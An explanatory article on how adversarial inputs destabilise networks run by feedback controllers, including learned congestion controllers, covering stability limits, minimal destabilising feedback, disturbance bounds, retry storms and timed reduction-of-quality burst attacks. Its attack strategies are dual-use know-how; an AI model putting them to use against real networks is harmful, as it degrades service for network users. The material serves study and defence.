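# How Adversarial Inputs Destabilise Networks Run by Learned Controllers

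## Feedback loops, learned controllers and the meaning of instability

A feedback controller measures a system, changes something about it, and measures again. Computer networks contain many such controllers. One sets how fast a laptop uploads a file, another divides radio capacity among mobile phones, and another starts extra servers when a website gets busy. For decades engineers wrote the rules for these controllers by hand, but more recently researchers have begun to replace some of the rules with ones derived from data, usually by machine learning. An adversarial input is a measurement, traffic pattern or network condition that somebody has chosen in order to make a controller act badly. In a feedback loop, one such input can cause more than one mistake, because the wrong action alters the network and so affects the next measurement the controller acts on. Work on these attacks therefore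 uses computer security to determine what an attacker can reach, and control theory to determine how the loop will respond.

### A sender and a queue

The textbook by Åström and Murray (2008), *Feedback Systems*, defines feedback as a connection between two systems in which each influences the other. A small example from networking is one computer sending packets across one link. Suppose the link forwards 1,000 packets a second. Packets that arrive faster than that wait in a queue, and each waiting packet adds a millisecond to the delay of those behind it. The sender knows how long the trip takes when the queue is empty, so it can subtract that time from what it measures and get the queueing delay alone. It aims for 50 milliseconds, using this rule:

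rate = 1,000 − k × (measured queueing delay − 50)

With k = 2 and a measured delay of 70 milliseconds, the sender slows to 960 packets a second, so the queue starts to drain at 40 packets a second.

In control engineering, the plant is the system under control, here the link with its queue. The measurement is the delay, and the action is the sending rate. The gain, k, sets how strongly the rate responds to a change in delay. The feedback delay is the time between an action and the measurement of its effect. A packet has to cross the queue and an acknowledgement has to come back before the sender can measure the effect. If that takes a tenth of a second, the sender is always reacting to the queue as it was a tenth of a second ago. The operating point, around which the loop normally settles, is a rate of 1,000 packets a second and a queue of 50.

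Feedback is useful because it lets a system respond to changes that nobody predicted. If other traffic takes part of the link, for instance, the queue grows and the sender backs off. But Åström and Murray also warn that feedback can itself create oscillation or runaway behaviour in a system that had neither. For example, a good thermostat switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches the chosen temperature, because heat arrives with a lag and the temperature would otherwise swing.

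### Congestion control

Real senders share links with strangers and do not know the capacity in advance. Congestion control is the set of rules by which each of them finds a rate that fills the link without swamping it. The need became obvious in the mid-1980s, when, as Åström and Murray recount, congestion could cut the early internet's throughput by a factor of a thousand. The remedy went into the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, and Allman, Paxson and Blanton (2009), in *TCP Congestion Control*, set out its standard form. Each sender keeps a congestion window, the amount of data it may have in flight before it must wait for acknowledgements. Once past the start-up phase it adds roughly one packet to the window per round trip, and when it detects a lost packet it cuts the window to about half the data then in flight:

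no loss: w → w + 1 per round trip  
loss: w → w / 2

This is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. A sender that loses a packet at a window of 40 drops to 20 and needs about twenty round trips to return to 40. If acknowledgements stop and a timer runs out, the standard requires a larger cut, to a single packet.

Packet loss is a late signal, since it usually means a queue has already overflowed. Other hand-written controllers, like the toy sender above, use delay instead. In their survey of the field in *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write that delay-based control can keep queues short but is sensitive to measurement noise and may leave capacity unused.

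### Controllers obtained from data

A learned controller can come about in three ways, and the difference matters to an attacker.

Some controllers are trained first and then left unchanged. Aurora, an early example, is a neural network that takes a recent history of delay, throughput and loss and outputs a change in sending rate. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Orca is a hybrid in which a trained network adjusts the congestion window at intervals and ordinary TCP handles the packet-by-packet work in between.

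PCC Vivace learns continuously. It tries different sending rates, scores each with a formula for how well the connection is doing, and moves towards whichever scored better. It has no finished rule to inspect, because each new measurement can change its next choice.

The remaining approach computes a controller directly from recorded data. In the simplest version, an engineer logs the plant's inputs and outputs and solves for the controller's gains in one calculation. A related method first fits a model to the data. Åström and Murray describe a web server whose processor load and memory use depend on two settings, the maximum number of simultaneous clients and how long an idle connection may stay open. Researchers used measurements to estimate how each setting affects each quantity near one operating point, with the processor 58% busy and memory 55% full. Any controller designed on that model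 depends on a few fitted numbers, so errors in the log carry through to the control. Sage, a congestion controller, falls between this approach and Aurora's because its designers trained a policy offline on recorded runs of many hand-written controllers.

As of late 2026, learned controllers have not got very far in congestion control. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, called the learned kind "in its early days" and compared it with two widely used hand-written algorithms, Cubic and BBR. Chen and colleagues still treat robustness as a question to answer before wide deployment. In radio networks, the O-RAN architecture formally provides for learned programs, which run as small applications that tune base stations through a shared controller. Yet Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, present networks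 run entirely by AI as where the field is heading. In the earlier stage they describe, models made recommendations while people or fixed rules kept the final decision. Cloud operators automate the movement of load and capacity on a huge scale, and learned controllers are candidates for choosing settings, like the web server's, that engineers have often found by trial and error. In vehicle traffic, learned controllers steer and space automated cars, which Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, count among the systems now moving quickly from prototypes to large-scale use.

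### Stability, in words and symbols

Write x for the state of a system, meaning every quantity needed to work out what it does next, and x* for its operating point. In the toy loop without feedback delay, the state is just the length of the queue. The operating point is stable if the state returns to it after any small enough disturbance. In symbols, there is some distance δ > 0 for which

‖x(0) − x*‖ < δ implies x(t) → x* as t → ∞,

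with the state staying close to x* on the way. Åström and Murray call this asymptotic stability and keep the bare word "stable" for a weaker property, that a state which starts nearby stays nearby, whether or not it ever returns. Here "stable" means the stronger one.

The definition promises nothing about large disturbances. For those the relevant object is the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system finds its way back:

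R = { x₀ : x(t) → x* when x(0) = x₀ }

A stable operating point can have a tiny region of attraction. Someone attacking the loop is often more interested in the distance to the edge of that region than in the behaviour near its centre.

Working out R exactly is hard. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else nearby. If it always falls as the system moves,

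dV/dt < 0 whenever x ≠ x*,

then the state has nowhere to go but x*. In the toy loop, take V to be the squared distance of the queue q from its target, (q − 50)². If the measurements arrived instantly, the queue would obey dq/dt = −k(q − 50), and therefore dV/dt = −2k(q − 50)², which is negative at every queue length except 50. With k = 2, about 37% of any deviation would remain after half a second. The proof fails once the feedback delay is put back, because the sending rate then depends on an old queue length and not the present one.

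A Lyapunov function also gives a safe estimate of the region of attraction. If V falls everywhere except x* inside the set where V ≤ r, every state in that set returns to x*. The estimate can be very cautious, since a different V might certify a larger set. If V falls at every possible state except x*, and grows without limit far from x*, the system returns to x* from anywhere. Åström and Murray note that stable systems have Lyapunov functions under fairly general conditions, but that finding one can be difficult.

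### Five outcomes that share a name

Papers on attacks use "instability" for results that have little in common, and the toy sender can produce most of them.

Divergence is growth without limit. If the toy sender's gain rises from 2 to 20 while the feedback delay stays at a tenth of a second, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and in theory the swings grow forever. In a real network, queue lengths and sending rates cannot fall below zero, so a diverging loop often ends up swinging between limits.

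That end state is a sustained oscillation, a repeating swing that the loop keeps up by itself. Mathematicians call the isolated kind a limit cycle and write it x(t + T) = x(t), where T is the period. Such an oscillation is not always a fault. A lone TCP sender that raises its window by one packet at a time and halves it on loss traces a sawtooth for as long as the transfer lasts, and TCP's designers accepted that. Whether the oscillation appears depends on the level of description. Åström and Murray model many TCP senders on one link using averages and leave out the transmission delays. In their model the sawtooth vanishes, and the windows and the queue settle to steady values. In their simulation of 60 senders, 20 drop out after half a second and the rest take up the free capacity.

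A forced oscillation looks the same on a graph but has a different cause. If the gain is set back to 2 and an attacker repeatedly adds 20 milliseconds to the measured delay for a few seconds and then removes it, the queue moves back and forth between 50 and 30 packets until the attacker stops. An experiment can tell the two apart only if it switches the attacker off and checks whether the oscillation continues.

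An attack can also reduce throughput while leaving the loop stable. If the attacker adds a constant 300 milliseconds, the sender computes a rate of 1,000 − 2 × 250 = 500 packets a second, the queue empties, and half the link's capacity goes unused. Nothing oscillates or grows, so the loop is stable by every definition in the previous section, but its new operating point is a bad one. Many reported attacks on throughput could be of this sort, and a stability proof would not protect against them.

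The last outcome is a bad state that persists after its cause has gone. It requires a system with more than one stable state. Åström and Murray's example is a genetic switch, in which two proteins each suppress production of the other. The system is stable with either protein dominant, but a large enough disturbance moves it into the other state's region of attraction, where it stays. Computer scientists call the equivalent in their own systems a metastable failure. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) quotes a definition in which a trigger causes a system under outside load to enter a bad state that persists after the trigger is removed.

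Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 5. A client that has no answer after 5 seconds tries again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server was still overloaded when the run ended half an hour later; with room for 35, it recovered. This is mainly because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times the client's timeout, so the server spends its time on requests that the client has already sent again, and 5 new requests a second can turn into 30 attempts. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the timeout. In their probabilistic model, the larger system passes from the healthy state to the overloaded one at a queue of roughly 40 with at least 30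 requests waiting to be retried, which is in effect the edge of the healthy state's region of attraction.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, reproduced the same kind of retry storm with a capacity of 35 requests per time step, a load of 30 and a retry every four steps. The system recovered from a mild surge, but a stronger one left a backlog that kept growing after the surge ended, because their model sets no limit on the queue. They trace the fault to the combination of parts. It is sensible to retry a request that gets no answer, and for a server to answer everything in its queue, but together these behaviours can lock the system into useless work. Serving original requests ahead of retries can remove the problem. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the persistent bad state was an oscillation in the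 number of active servers, so the five outcomes can overlap.

This kind of instability can occur without machine learning or an attacker. In October 2025 a software defect cut off Amazon's DynamoDB database service in one region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had restored the service's address records by 2:25 a.m., but the system that tracks physical servers stayed in "congestive collapse". It had so many servers to re-register that attempts timed out, and each time-out added more work to the queue. From 4:14 engineers throttled incoming work and restarted machines selectively, and by 5:28 the backlog of registrations had cleared. Later that morning, health checks began to alternate between failing and passing, which repeatedly removed capacity from service and restored it. Network configuration that arrived late was an external cause of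 this alternation, but the alternation also added load to the health-check system and made the problem worse. AWS's account does not establish how much the late configuration and the added load each contributed.

Every experiment described below carries the name of the outcome it showed.

### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker can do to a loop depends first on access. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access and assumes at each that the attacker knows the code and parameters but not the secret keys.

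The least privileged attacker controls only a host, an ordinary machine on the network, which can send any traffic and lie about what it has received. TCP's designers encountered this problem early. Allman and colleagues mention receivers that split one acknowledgement into many to inflate a sender's window, and the standard recommends counting acknowledged bytes for this reason. An attacker on the path, who controls one or more links, can also delay, drop, alter or inject packets. Encryption protects the packets' contents but not their timing, which delay-based controllers measure. An operator, or an intruder with an operator's privileges, can do all this anywhere in the network and also change its configuration. Meier and colleagues worked through attacks on Blink, Pytheas and PCC, three systems that make decisions based on live traffic, and some of the attacks required control of only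 a host.

The other distinction concerns when the attack happens. An attacker may interfere with the running loop, either by falsifying the measurements or, as Chen and colleagues do in the more realistic half of their tests, by changing the network conditions and leaving the controller to measure them correctly. An attacker may also corrupt the data or training used to produce the controller. Ma and colleagues make the same distinction for robots and automated vehicles, between manipulating a system while it operates and planting a hidden trigger or bias before it is deployed. The two kinds of attack are clearly separate when a controller is trained and then fixed. False measurements stop mattering soon after they stop arriving, unless they have pushed the loop into another state, while a corrupted training set affects the controller for as long as it is in use. They are not separate when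 a controller keeps learning in operation, because its measurements are also its training data and an attacker on the path can affect both at once.

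## How gain and delay set the limit of stability

The Lyapunov proof for the toy sender broke down once its measurements arrived late. A loop with late measurements can still be stable if its gain is small enough, and the longer the delay, the smaller the gain has to be. The simplest loop with this property moves in steps. Let x(k) be the queue's distance from its target at step k, and let each correction use a measurement that is d steps old:

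x(k+1) = x(k) − g × x(k−d)

If the toy sender updates its rate ten times a second, one step is a tenth of a second. The gain of 2 in its rule then becomes g = 0.2, because each rate acts on the queue for only a tenth of a second before the next correction.

### Working out the limit

The loop is stable when

0 < g < 2 cos(dπ / (2d+1)).

With no delay, the gain limit is 2. One step of delay halves it to 1, two steps lower it to 0.618, and three lower it to 0.445.

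The formula gives the gain g at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting x(k) = zᵏ into the loop, where z may be a complex number, gives z^(d+1) − z^d + g = 0. A solution dies away if |z| is below 1 and grows if |z| is above 1. As g rises from zero, a solution first reaches |z| = 1 at exactly the limit above, where the swing repeats every 4d + 2 steps. Unless the delay is very short, it is then close to a quarter of a cycle, so by the time a measurement takes effect, the queue has moved too far for the correction to oppose the swing.

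Three short runs show behaviour on both sides of the stability limit. Each run starts after the queue has been 10 packets above target for one full delay period.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.8, d = 1 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| g = 1.2, d = 1 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |
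| g = 0.8, d = 2 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

The first run settles because its gain is below the limit of 1, and the second diverges because its gain is above that limit. The third run has the same gain as the first, but its extra step of delay lowers the limit to 0.618, so it also diverges.

The same equation arises in neural network training when a processor applies corrections computed from out-of-date parameters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, proved the limit in the equivalent form 2 sin(π/(4d+2)). In their simulation, a step size of 0.2 caused rapid divergence at a delay of 10, where the limit is 0.149. When they trained a small regression model on real data, the largest stable step size again fell in proportion to one over the delay.

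The limit is simpler for a controller that acts continuously, whose gain times delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. With a gain of 2, the toy sender therefore stays stable up to a delay of almost 0.8 seconds. An attacker could not make a running connection oscillate just by adding that much delay, because delay added to a loop that measures delay makes the measurements false as well as late. The sender would treat the extra delay as congestion, and an extra 700 milliseconds would stop it sending altogether.

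### The same limit in congestion control

*Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) reviews a π/2 stability condition for networks of many senders and links. The condition is exact when there is one congested link and all round-trip times are equal. In that case, sending rates at the stability limit oscillate with a period of four round trips, as in the toy loop.

Zhang, Kang and Loguinov (2004), in *Delayed Stability and Performance of Distributed Congestion Control*, analysed a controller of this family whose equation for one sender on one link reduces to the toy loop. With a gain of 0.5, it settled at delays of zero, one and two steps but diverged at three, because the stability limit on the gain falls from 0.618 at two steps to 0.445 at three. They then simulated the controller packet by packet on a link of 50 megabits per second. At a round-trip time of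 90 milliseconds, the rate settled after some swings. At 120 milliseconds, it kept oscillating and repeatedly overshot the link's capacity by 200%.

Ordinary TCP also has a stability limit. In *Linear Stability of TCP/RED and a Scalable Control*, Low, Paganini and colleagues (2003) included the transmission delays that Åström and Murray's averaged model leaves out. They simulated 50 senders on a link that carries 9,000 packets a second and marks packets more often as its average queue grows, a scheme called RED. At a round-trip delay of 40 milliseconds, each sender's window followed its usual sawtooth, but the average window was steady. At 200 milliseconds, the average window kept oscillating. Neither result changed when short web transfers made up 10% or 30% of the traffic, so random background traffic was not the cause of the oscillation.

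The linear model predicted reasonably well the delay at which the simulated loop lost stability. It also predicted that the loop becomes unstable when the link gets faster or when there are fewer senders. In both cases each sender's window is larger, which raises the gain that TCP contributes. In this model, adding senders therefore makes the loop more stable.

On a link with a large buffer, larger windows make TCP's stability condition harder to meet, which agrees with Low and colleagues. Kelly first argued that full buffers would help to stabilise TCP, because they lengthen round trips and so enlarge the windows. He withdrew the argument in a corrected version of the paper because it had assumed a loss rate that climbs smoothly with load, whereas a link with a large buffer drops only the traffic that exceeds its capacity.

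Delay does not have to lower the limit in every design. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their controller combined a new number, its latest sending rate, with old feedback about an earlier rate. They changed it to correct the earlier rate. In the toy loop the change gives

x(k+1) = x(k−d) − g × x(k−d) = (1 − g) × x(k−d),

which is stable for any g between 0 and 2, however long the delay. With g = 0.8 and d = 2, the setting that diverged in the table, the deviation now falls to a fifth of its size every three steps. Convergence is slower when the delay is long, since each deviation gets one correction per delay. Zhang and colleagues proved the general version for linear systems with a symmetric matrix of coefficients, and it holds even when every sender has a different delay. Their first simulated implementation still swung for a while before settling, because routers averaged their measurements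 over time, and a change to the senders removed the swings.

*Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025) studies many senders sharing one resource and links their stability under arbitrary delay to a "market equilibrium" that underlies the model. If that equilibrium is unstable, a long enough delay makes the system oscillate instead of staying at its best operating point.

Most of these results are local, meaning that they describe small disturbances around an operating point. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) uses stability analysis to explain an oscillation that regularly occurs when BBR and CUBIC, both hand-written controllers, share a link, and identifies which networks are prone to it. It leaves a fuller treatment of delay for later work, along with the question of which starting conditions lead back to equilibrium.

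### Why a learned controller is exposed

In the toy loop, an engineer chooses a single gain, g, and can check it against the limit. A neural network has no single gain because the slope of its output with respect to its input varies with the input. For small disturbances, the slope at the current operating point acts as g.

Suppose a learned sender measures delay and packet loss. With no loss, its rate responds to delay with a slope equivalent to g = 0.4. At 2% loss, which was rare in its training data, the slope is equivalent to g = 1.2. With one step of feedback delay, the loop is stable only if g is below 1. An attacker who keeps the loss at 2% therefore moves the loop from a setting in which deviations die out to the one in the second row of the table, assuming the operating point does not change. The attacker does this without altering the controller's code. Because the interference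 is constant, the swing comes from the loop and not from the timing of the attack.

The attacker has to falsify the right measurement. In this loop, adding a constant error to the measured delay would not change the controller's slope, because the queue would shift until the measured delay was back on target, where the slope is the same as before. Added feedback delay can also push the loop past the stability limit, as the third row shows. A controller that keeps learning may cross the limit without an attacker if its parameters drift towards a higher gain.

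All of this is inference from the arithmetic of feedback. No published experiment appears to show an attacker pushing a real learned network controller past its stability limit through its slope. Poor performance under attack would not be enough evidence, because an attack can lower throughput while the loop stays stable. An experiment would have to measure the slope and delay at the operating point, use them to predict the onset of oscillation, and confirm that oscillation begins where predicted.

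The gain of the loop can change because of the network as well as the controller. *Convergence Properties of PF-Exec* (2026) analyses a controller that allocates bandwidth, in which load is demand divided by bandwidth. The response of load to a small change in bandwidth is therefore demand divided by bandwidth squared, so halving the bandwidth quadruples the response. Taking bandwidth away thus raises the gain of the loop without any change to the controller. But the same paper reports that a controller with a fixed step size collapses in deep overload, where this response is steepest, while one with a learned gain recovers its performance. A learned controller can therefore be safer than a fixed one if it has learned to act more gently where the network reacts more strongly.

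Engineers can limit how steep a network gets. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs. It is the network's largest gain over all inputs. *Beyond Wave Variables* (2025), on a learned system for operating robots at a distance, estimates L and takes a value of at most 1 as a safeguard against oscillation. That rule does not carry over to a queue. The third run in the table diverges with a slope of 0.8, because the queue accumulates every past error and adds a large gain of its own.

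In congestion control, *Canopy* (2024) trains a controller so that a small amount of noise in the observed network state cannot drastically change the congestion window. It also requires the controller not to enlarge the window when queueing delay stays high, or shrink it when the delay is near zero. The first requirement in effect limits the slope over a chosen range of noise. It does not prove that the whole loop is stable, because stability also depends on the delay and the link.

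Ma and colleagues argue more broadly that small errors grow as they pass round an automated system's loop of perception, decision and action. In the toy loop, errors grow only beyond the stability limit and shrink below it.

### The smallest feedback that destabilises a loop

An attacker who can both observe a system and inject signals into it can also build a second feedback loop around the first. How strong must that loop be to destabilise the system?

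Let G be the path from the place where the attacker injects a signal to the place where the attacker observes the result, with the legitimate controller running as normal. Feed in a steady sine wave, let the response settle, and divide the size of the output by the size of the input. The largest ratio over all frequencies is the peak gain, ‖G‖. Let Δ be the attacker's own device, which turns what the attacker observes into what the attacker injects. If both are linear and stable on their own, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the combination is stable whenever

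‖Δ‖ < 1 / ‖G‖.

This is because each trip round the new loop multiplies a signal's size by at most ‖Δ‖ × ‖G‖, so the signal fades if that product is below 1. Engineers use the theorem to show that a design tolerates a given error in their model of the plant. Glenn and Reid (2026), in *H∞ Minimal Destabilizing Feedback for Vulnerability Analysis and Attack Design*, use it to find the smallest gain an attacker needs. That gain is 1/‖G‖, and there is always a linear device with exactly that gain that brings the linear system to the edge of stability.

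Take a weight on a spring with a little friction, for which

G(s) = 1 / (s² + 0.2s + 1).

Here s is the rate of change and 0.2 is the damping, or friction. A constant push of size 1 moves the weight by 1. A push that alternates at close to the spring's natural frequency moves it by about 5.03, the peak gain, so the smallest destabilising feedback has a gain of about 0.20. This feedback pushes in the direction the weight is already moving, just hard enough to cancel the friction. The timing matters greatly, because an attacker who pushed in proportion to the weight's position would need a gain of 1, enough to cancel the spring. Doubling the damping to 0.4 lowers the peak gain to about 2.55 and raises the attacker's minimum to about 0.39.

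The minimum is only a boundary, and Glenn and Reid show that a nonlinear system may survive it. Their example is

x₁′ = x₂  
x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ − x₂³ + w,

where a prime means a rate of change, w is the attacker's input and the attacker observes x₂. Near the operating point the cubic term is negligible. The peak gain is 1, and the minimal attack is to set w = x₂. In the linear approximation this removes all the damping, so a swing would continue forever at the same size. In the full system the cubic term still provides some friction. The energy-like quantity V = ½(x₁² + x₂²) changes at the rate −x₂⁴, and the system still returns to rest, though slowly.

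If the attacker raises the gain slightly, to 1 + ε, the rate of change of V becomes x₂²(ε − x₂²). This is positive while x₂ is small, so the operating point is unstable. Glenn and Reid prove that, for every system in a broad class of nonlinear systems, some slight increase over the minimum guarantees instability. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the extra gain moves the critical solution across the boundary, instead of along it or back.

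The guarantee applies to the operating point and does not determine how far the system will move from it. In the example, the cubic term becomes dominant again once the swing has grown, and for small ε the system settles into a sustained oscillation with an amplitude of about 1.15√ε. An attacker who exceeds the minimum by 1% produces a swing of about 0.12. The system is then unstable by the definition, but a swing of that size might not matter to an operator.

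The theory also assumes an attacker who knows G well, at least near the frequency where it peaks. Glenn and Reid leave attacks with incomplete knowledge, and whether a defender would notice an attack, to later work. They cite earlier studies that applied minimal attacks to models of power grids, social networks and water systems, but run no tests on a communication network. The useful quantity for a defender is the peak gain of each path that an outsider can both observe and influence, because adding damping to such a path raises the strength an attack needs.

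### Disturbances that defeat every controller

A destabilising feedback attack exploits a weakness in a particular loop that a better controller might remove, but some disturbances are too large for any controller. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive formulas for when a disturbance is too large in a discrete-time linear system. The controller knows the present state exactly but does not know the next disturbance. Its action and the disturbance are each limited in size, and the controller fails if the state ever leaves a permitted range.

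With a single state the system is

x(k+1) = λ x(k) + u(k) + w(k),

where u is the controller's action, of size at most U, and w is the disturbance, of size at most W. The state must stay between −X and X. The number λ describes what the plant does when left alone: a deviation shrinks if λ is below 1 and grows if λ is above 1. As long as λX is larger than U, the formulas of Trodden and colleagues give the largest disturbance that any controller can survive:

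λ < 1: W = (1 − λ)X + U  
λ ≥ 1: W = U / λ

With U = 10 and X = 100, the limit is 35 for a stable plant with λ = 0.75 and 8 for an unstable plant with λ = 1.25, which is less than the controller's own strength. Widening the permitted range to 200 raises the stable plant's limit to 60 but leaves the unstable plant's at 8. The wider range helps the stable plant because the pull back towards zero gets stronger as the deviation grows. In the unstable plant, a larger deviation grows faster, so once it exceeds what the controller can correct, a wider range only delays the failure.

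A run with λ = 1.25 shows how sharp the change is. If the disturbance never exceeds 7, the controller can keep the state within 7 forever, because the plant turns a deviation of 7 into 8.75 and the controller can cancel up to 10. If the disturbance is 9 and always pushes outwards, the first push moves the state from 0 to 9. The plant turns that into 11.25, the controller subtracts 10, and the next push brings the state to 10.25. The growth per step is small at first, but the state passes 100 at step 15, and no choice of actions could have prevented it.

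Trodden and colleagues propose the outward push as a strategy for an attacker. In a system with several states, the attacker picks one direction in which the plant's behaviour reduces to a single number like λ, watches the state along that direction, and always pushes away from the centre with full strength. If the disturbance exceeds their bound, this strategy is certain to drive the state out of its range in finite time. Cancelling the controller's action completely, a more obvious attack on an unstable plant, would take a disturbance as strong as the action itself. The bound shows that a disturbance smaller by a factor of λ is enough.

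One of the paper's examples has two states, limited to ±5 and ±2, and an action that can range from −0.5 to 1. Without control, deviations grow by factors of 1.2 and 1.5 per step. By the paper's formula, a disturbance of about 0.29 on each state is enough to make every controller fail. With more than one state, the formulas give only sufficient conditions, so the true limit can be lower. In numerical tests, the bounds were tight in some cases and conservative in others.

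The result applies to learned controllers because it covers every rule that turns the present state into an action, even a rule that changes over time. Training therefore cannot overcome the limit. A controller that can cope with a disturbance below the limit may exist, but training may not produce it. If the plant is stable, leaving the permitted range need not mean instability in the strict sense, because the state may return as soon as the disturbance stops.

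How much this matters for networks depends on the plant. A plain queue keeps whatever backlog it has, so λ equals 1, and no controller can keep its length bounded if competing traffic can outweigh the largest change the controller can make. Isaacs and colleagues and Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated retry storms in which the overloaded servers look more like the unstable case, because past a certain point the backlog grows on its own. Those models are not linear, but by analogy, an attacker would need less traffic to keep such a server overloaded than the operator would have to shed for it to recover.

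## Timed disturbances that keep a system from settling

A stable loop takes time to return to its operating point after a disturbance, and it works badly until it does. Queues overflow and then run empty, and senders that have backed off leave capacity unused. An attacker can keep the loop in this condition indefinitely by sending a short burst each time it has nearly recovered, while sending nothing most of the time. Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta (2004) named this a reduction-of-quality attack in *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources*. They were considering hand-written protocols, mainly TCP, but the idea applies to any controller that needs time to recover.

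### Recovery time and attack potency

Their model describes connections whose sending rates respond to congestion. For connection r, with sending rate xᵣ,

dxᵣ/dt = κ (wᵣ − xᵣ × pᵣ),

where pᵣ is the sum of the prices of the links on its route. A link's price is its congestion signal, for example the share of packets it marks or drops, and it rises with the load. The constant wᵣ makes the rate climb steadily, and the second term cuts it in proportion to its present size, as in additive increase, multiplicative decrease. The gain is κ. The model has no feedback delay, and a Lyapunov function proves that the rates return to a single operating point wherever they start.

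The proof does not establish how quickly they return. Near the operating point, the deviations follow a linear equation, and each eigenvalue of its matrix is the rate at which one pattern of deviations decays. The smallest eigenvalue, λ, is the rate for the slowest pattern, so it determines how quickly the whole system recovers. After time 1/λ, about 37% of that pattern remains.

For example, a single sender on a link of capacity 10, with a price of 0.2/(10 − load), w = 1.8 and κ = 1, settles at a rate of 9, where the price is 0.2 and λ = 2. If a burst takes up 5 units of capacity, the sender moves toward a new rate of 4.5, where the corresponding value, λ′, is 4. Its rate therefore falls about twice as fast as it later recovers.

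Guirguis and colleagues measure such an attack by its potency:

potency = damage / cost^(1/Ω)

The number Ω describes how aggressive the attacker is. At Ω = 1 the potency is simply damage divided by cost. As Ω grows, cost matters less, and an ordinary flood is the extreme case. For bursts of rate δ in the model above, they set

damage = δ (1/λ′ + 1/λ)  
cost = δ / (1/λ′ + 1/λ).

The bracket is roughly the time one cycle takes to fall to the lower rate and return. A loop that recovers slowly wastes more capacity after each burst and lets the attacker wait longer before the next one.

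The researchers calculated potency for two links in a row, with capacities of 10 and 5, and three connections, one of which crosses both links. Potency was highest at an intermediate burst rate, both at Ω = 1 and at Ω = 2. They argue that weak bursts do little damage and strong ones cost too much. But at Ω = 1, δ cancels from the formula and leaves (1/λ′ + 1/λ)². If stronger bursts speed up the descent, as they say, this expression can only fall as bursts get stronger, so an intermediate peak at Ω = 1 does not follow from the formula as printed. In the one-link example, potency peaks at a burst rate of C(Ω − 1)/Ω, where C is the capacity. This rate is zero at Ω = 1, half the capacity at Ω = 2, and close to the full capacity for an attacker who hardly cares about cost. The packet-level simulations are better evidence for an intermediate optimum, because the researchers measured damage and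 cost directly, as throughput lost and attack traffic on the link. In those simulations, potency peaked at an intermediate rate for bursts of a fixed total size.

### What the bursts cost in practice

The simulated link carried 2,000 packets a second and served 19 TCP connections besides the attacker. With an ordinary queue, which drops packets only when it is full, the attacker averaged 44 packets a second and reduced the other senders' combined throughput by 475, almost a quarter of the link's capacity, for a potency of 10.7. With a queue that used RED to signal congestion early, the potency was 8.3. RED normally keeps delay steady, but the attack raised the standard deviation of the queueing delay from 8.5 to 37.5 milliseconds with RED, compared with a rise from 32 to 42 with the ordinary queue. The attacker's average throughput was similar to that of the other senders, so a filter for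 unusually heavy senders would have missed it. Bursts that came too close together lowered the potency, presumably because they hit senders that had not yet recovered.

A more detailed equation model of the same link with RED predicted a potency of only 2.15. It leaves out TCP's timeouts and the slow restart that follows them, so these probably caused a good part of the damage in the simulation, rather than the smooth recovery that λ describes.

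For the Internet experiments, Guirguis and colleagues put a 10-megabit router in their laboratory and ran six TCP connections through it, to a local server, to one across the Atlantic, or to both. For comparison, they ran an earlier attack, the shrew, which times its bursts so that TCP senders keep timing out.

| Connections and attack | Normal throughput (Mbps) | Under attack (Mbps) | Attack traffic (Mbps) | Potency |
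|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local server | 8.45 | 4.47 | 0.45 | about 9 |
| Transatlantic server | 8.08 | 3.6 | 0.37 | about 12 |
| Three of each | 8.45 | 3.7 | 0.45 | over 10.5 |
| Transatlantic server, shrew attack | 8.08 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 4.3 |

The shrew attack did more damage in total but needed about four times the traffic. The bottleneck in all these runs was a laboratory router with only six connections behind it, so the figures are weak evidence of what would happen on a busy link that carries thousands.

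This is forced oscillation. In the model, the rates return to their operating point when the bursts stop. The attacker relies on this recovery, which each new burst disrupts, so proving the loop stable does not defend against the attack. Guirguis and colleagues add that strong attack traffic could prevent the loop from converging at all while a burst lasts.

### Would different rules help?

A sender that cut its rate less sharply, or raised it more quickly afterwards, would lose less to each burst. Guirguis and colleagues warned that this protection would make sharing between senders less fair. Suppose two senders share a link at rates of 10 and 30. Halving both rates shrinks the gap from 20 to 10, and adding the same amount to both leaves it at 10, so repeated cycles bring the rates together. If the senders subtract a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap stays at 20. If they multiply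 when raising their rates as well as when cutting them, the second sender always has three times the rate of the first.

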